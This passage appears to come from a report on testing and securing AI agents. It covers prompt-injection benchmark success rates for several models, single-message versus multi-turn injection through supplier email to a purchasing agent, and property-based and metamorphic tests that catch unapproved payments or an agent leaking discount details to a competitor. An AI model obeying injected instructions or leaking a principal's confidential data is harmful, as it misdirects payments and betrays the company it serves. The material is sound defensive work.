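This limits what we can conclude from the results for Fable 5.1. Gray Swan built its benchmark from attacks that people had written against other models in competitions and that worked on several of them. Models targeted in those competitions usually score worse because the attacks fit them closely, so Anthropic leaves them out of the comparison. The 1.0% is therefore the success rate of attacks that nobody had tailored to Fable 5.1. The rate also depends on which attacks are included. Leaving out the targeted models allowed Anthropic to add nine scenarios and 670 attacks,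 and the rate for Opus 5 after 15 attempts rose from 2.0% on the smaller set to 4.8% on the larger one.

Anthropic warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security, so it also runs tests in which the attacker refines each attempt. It considers these tests harsher than real attacks, because a real attacker usually can't practise on the exact system and risks detection with every try. This argument is reasonable for a bank's internal agent but weaker for the purchasing agent, which accepts email from anyone and may reply to it.

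An attacker who gets replies can also build up to a request gradually. SC Media's *Cisco study finds major frontier models susceptible to multi-turn prompt injection attacks* reports on tests of 15 commercial models. Attacks on GPT-5.4 succeeded 2.7% of the time with a single message and 24.7% of the time over a conversation. For Claude Opus 4.6, the figures were 3.6% and 16.2%. The ranking of the models also changed, and Amazon's Nova Micro was more vulnerable to single messages than to conversations. Cisco tested the models directly, without the software of a finished product, so these rates don't carry over to emails sent to an agent. But a supplier who corresponds with the purchasing agent for a week is closer to the conversation tests than to the single-message ones.

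A limit enforced at the point of action does not weaken with repeated attempts. If the payment service always refuses unapproved payments above $500, sending a hundred forged emails is no more likely to produce such a payment than sending one. An attacker may still find a mistake in the service's code, but an engineer can then fix it, and the fix will work every time.

### Testing what must hold in every run

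Ordinary software tests give a program an input and compare the output with the right answer. This works badly for agents because many outputs can be right. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) suggest drawing on two older methods that don't need a single right answer.

The first is property-based testing, in which software generates a large number of different situations and checks that certain statements are true in all of them. For the purchasing agent, these statements might be:

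- The agent never pays the same invoice twice.
- No payment exceeds the amount on its invoice.
- Every payment above $500 has an earlier approval from a manager.
- Every account that receives money is in the supplier register.

The test software would then vary everything else. It could generate invoices for $499.99, $500 and $500.01, bills in euros, two suppliers with similar names, and an invoice service that fails halfway through. It would ignore how the agent words its emails and the order in which it calls its tools. It would take the results from a test bank's records instead of the agent's own report.

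It makes sense to test the payment service separately from the agent, because an engineer can send it thousands of artificial requests in minutes without running a model. The service should always give the same answer to the same request, so a single wrong answer reveals a fault that the engineer can reproduce and repair. Tests of the whole agent are slower and give only failure rates, with the upper bounds calculated above. They are still necessary because the agent might find a way to spend money without using the service.

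The second method is metamorphic testing, which checks whether the results of different runs relate to each other as they should. If a clerk writes "settle this invoice" instead of "pay this invoice", the payee and the amount should stay the same. An unrelated newsletter in the mailbox should not change the payment either.

Comparing runs can also expose leaks that monitoring a single run can't detect. The company could run the search for cheaper bolts 100 times with a small discount on the current supplier's invoice and 100 times with a large one, with everything else unchanged. If the agent writes to the competitor in 80 of the first 100 runs and 15 of the second 100, its emails reveal something about the discount. The company needs many runs of each kind because the agent's behaviour would vary even if the discount had no influence. This test can find a leak before the agent goes into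 use, but it can't stop one in progress, and it finds only leaks that depend on something the testers thought to change.

*Measuring Security Without Fooling Ourselves* (Abdelnabi, Hicks and colleagues, 2026) criticises the common practice of reporting an agent's test results from one run or as an average over several. It recommends running the agent repeatedly on the same task and reporting its worst result, the variation between runs and how often it fails in a way that matters for security. An average can hide serious failures, because an agent that handles 99.9% of invoices correctly scores well even if it sends the remaining 0.1% to a fraudster.

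Hsu and colleagues go further for the most important properties. Their scheme withholds approval from an agent that fails any of its minimum safety requirements, however good its average performance is. A single exception disproves a claim that a platform keeps all its agents within certain limits. The scheme also gives each result an expiry date, and a new model, an added tool or wider permissions can invalidate the result sooner.

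Few developers test agents this thoroughly. Huo and colleagues cite a study of open-source agent projects in which only 7% to 8% of tests covered security, speed, resilience or similar requirements. They also say no complete framework yet exists for handling non-determinism across an agent's prompts, model, tools and memory. A company can write the four payment properties above without such a framework, because they rely only on bank records, invoices, an approval log and a supplier register. "The agent pays only genuine invoices" is harder to test, because someone must first decide which test invoices are genuine, and the agent may later meet a kind of fraud missing from the tests.
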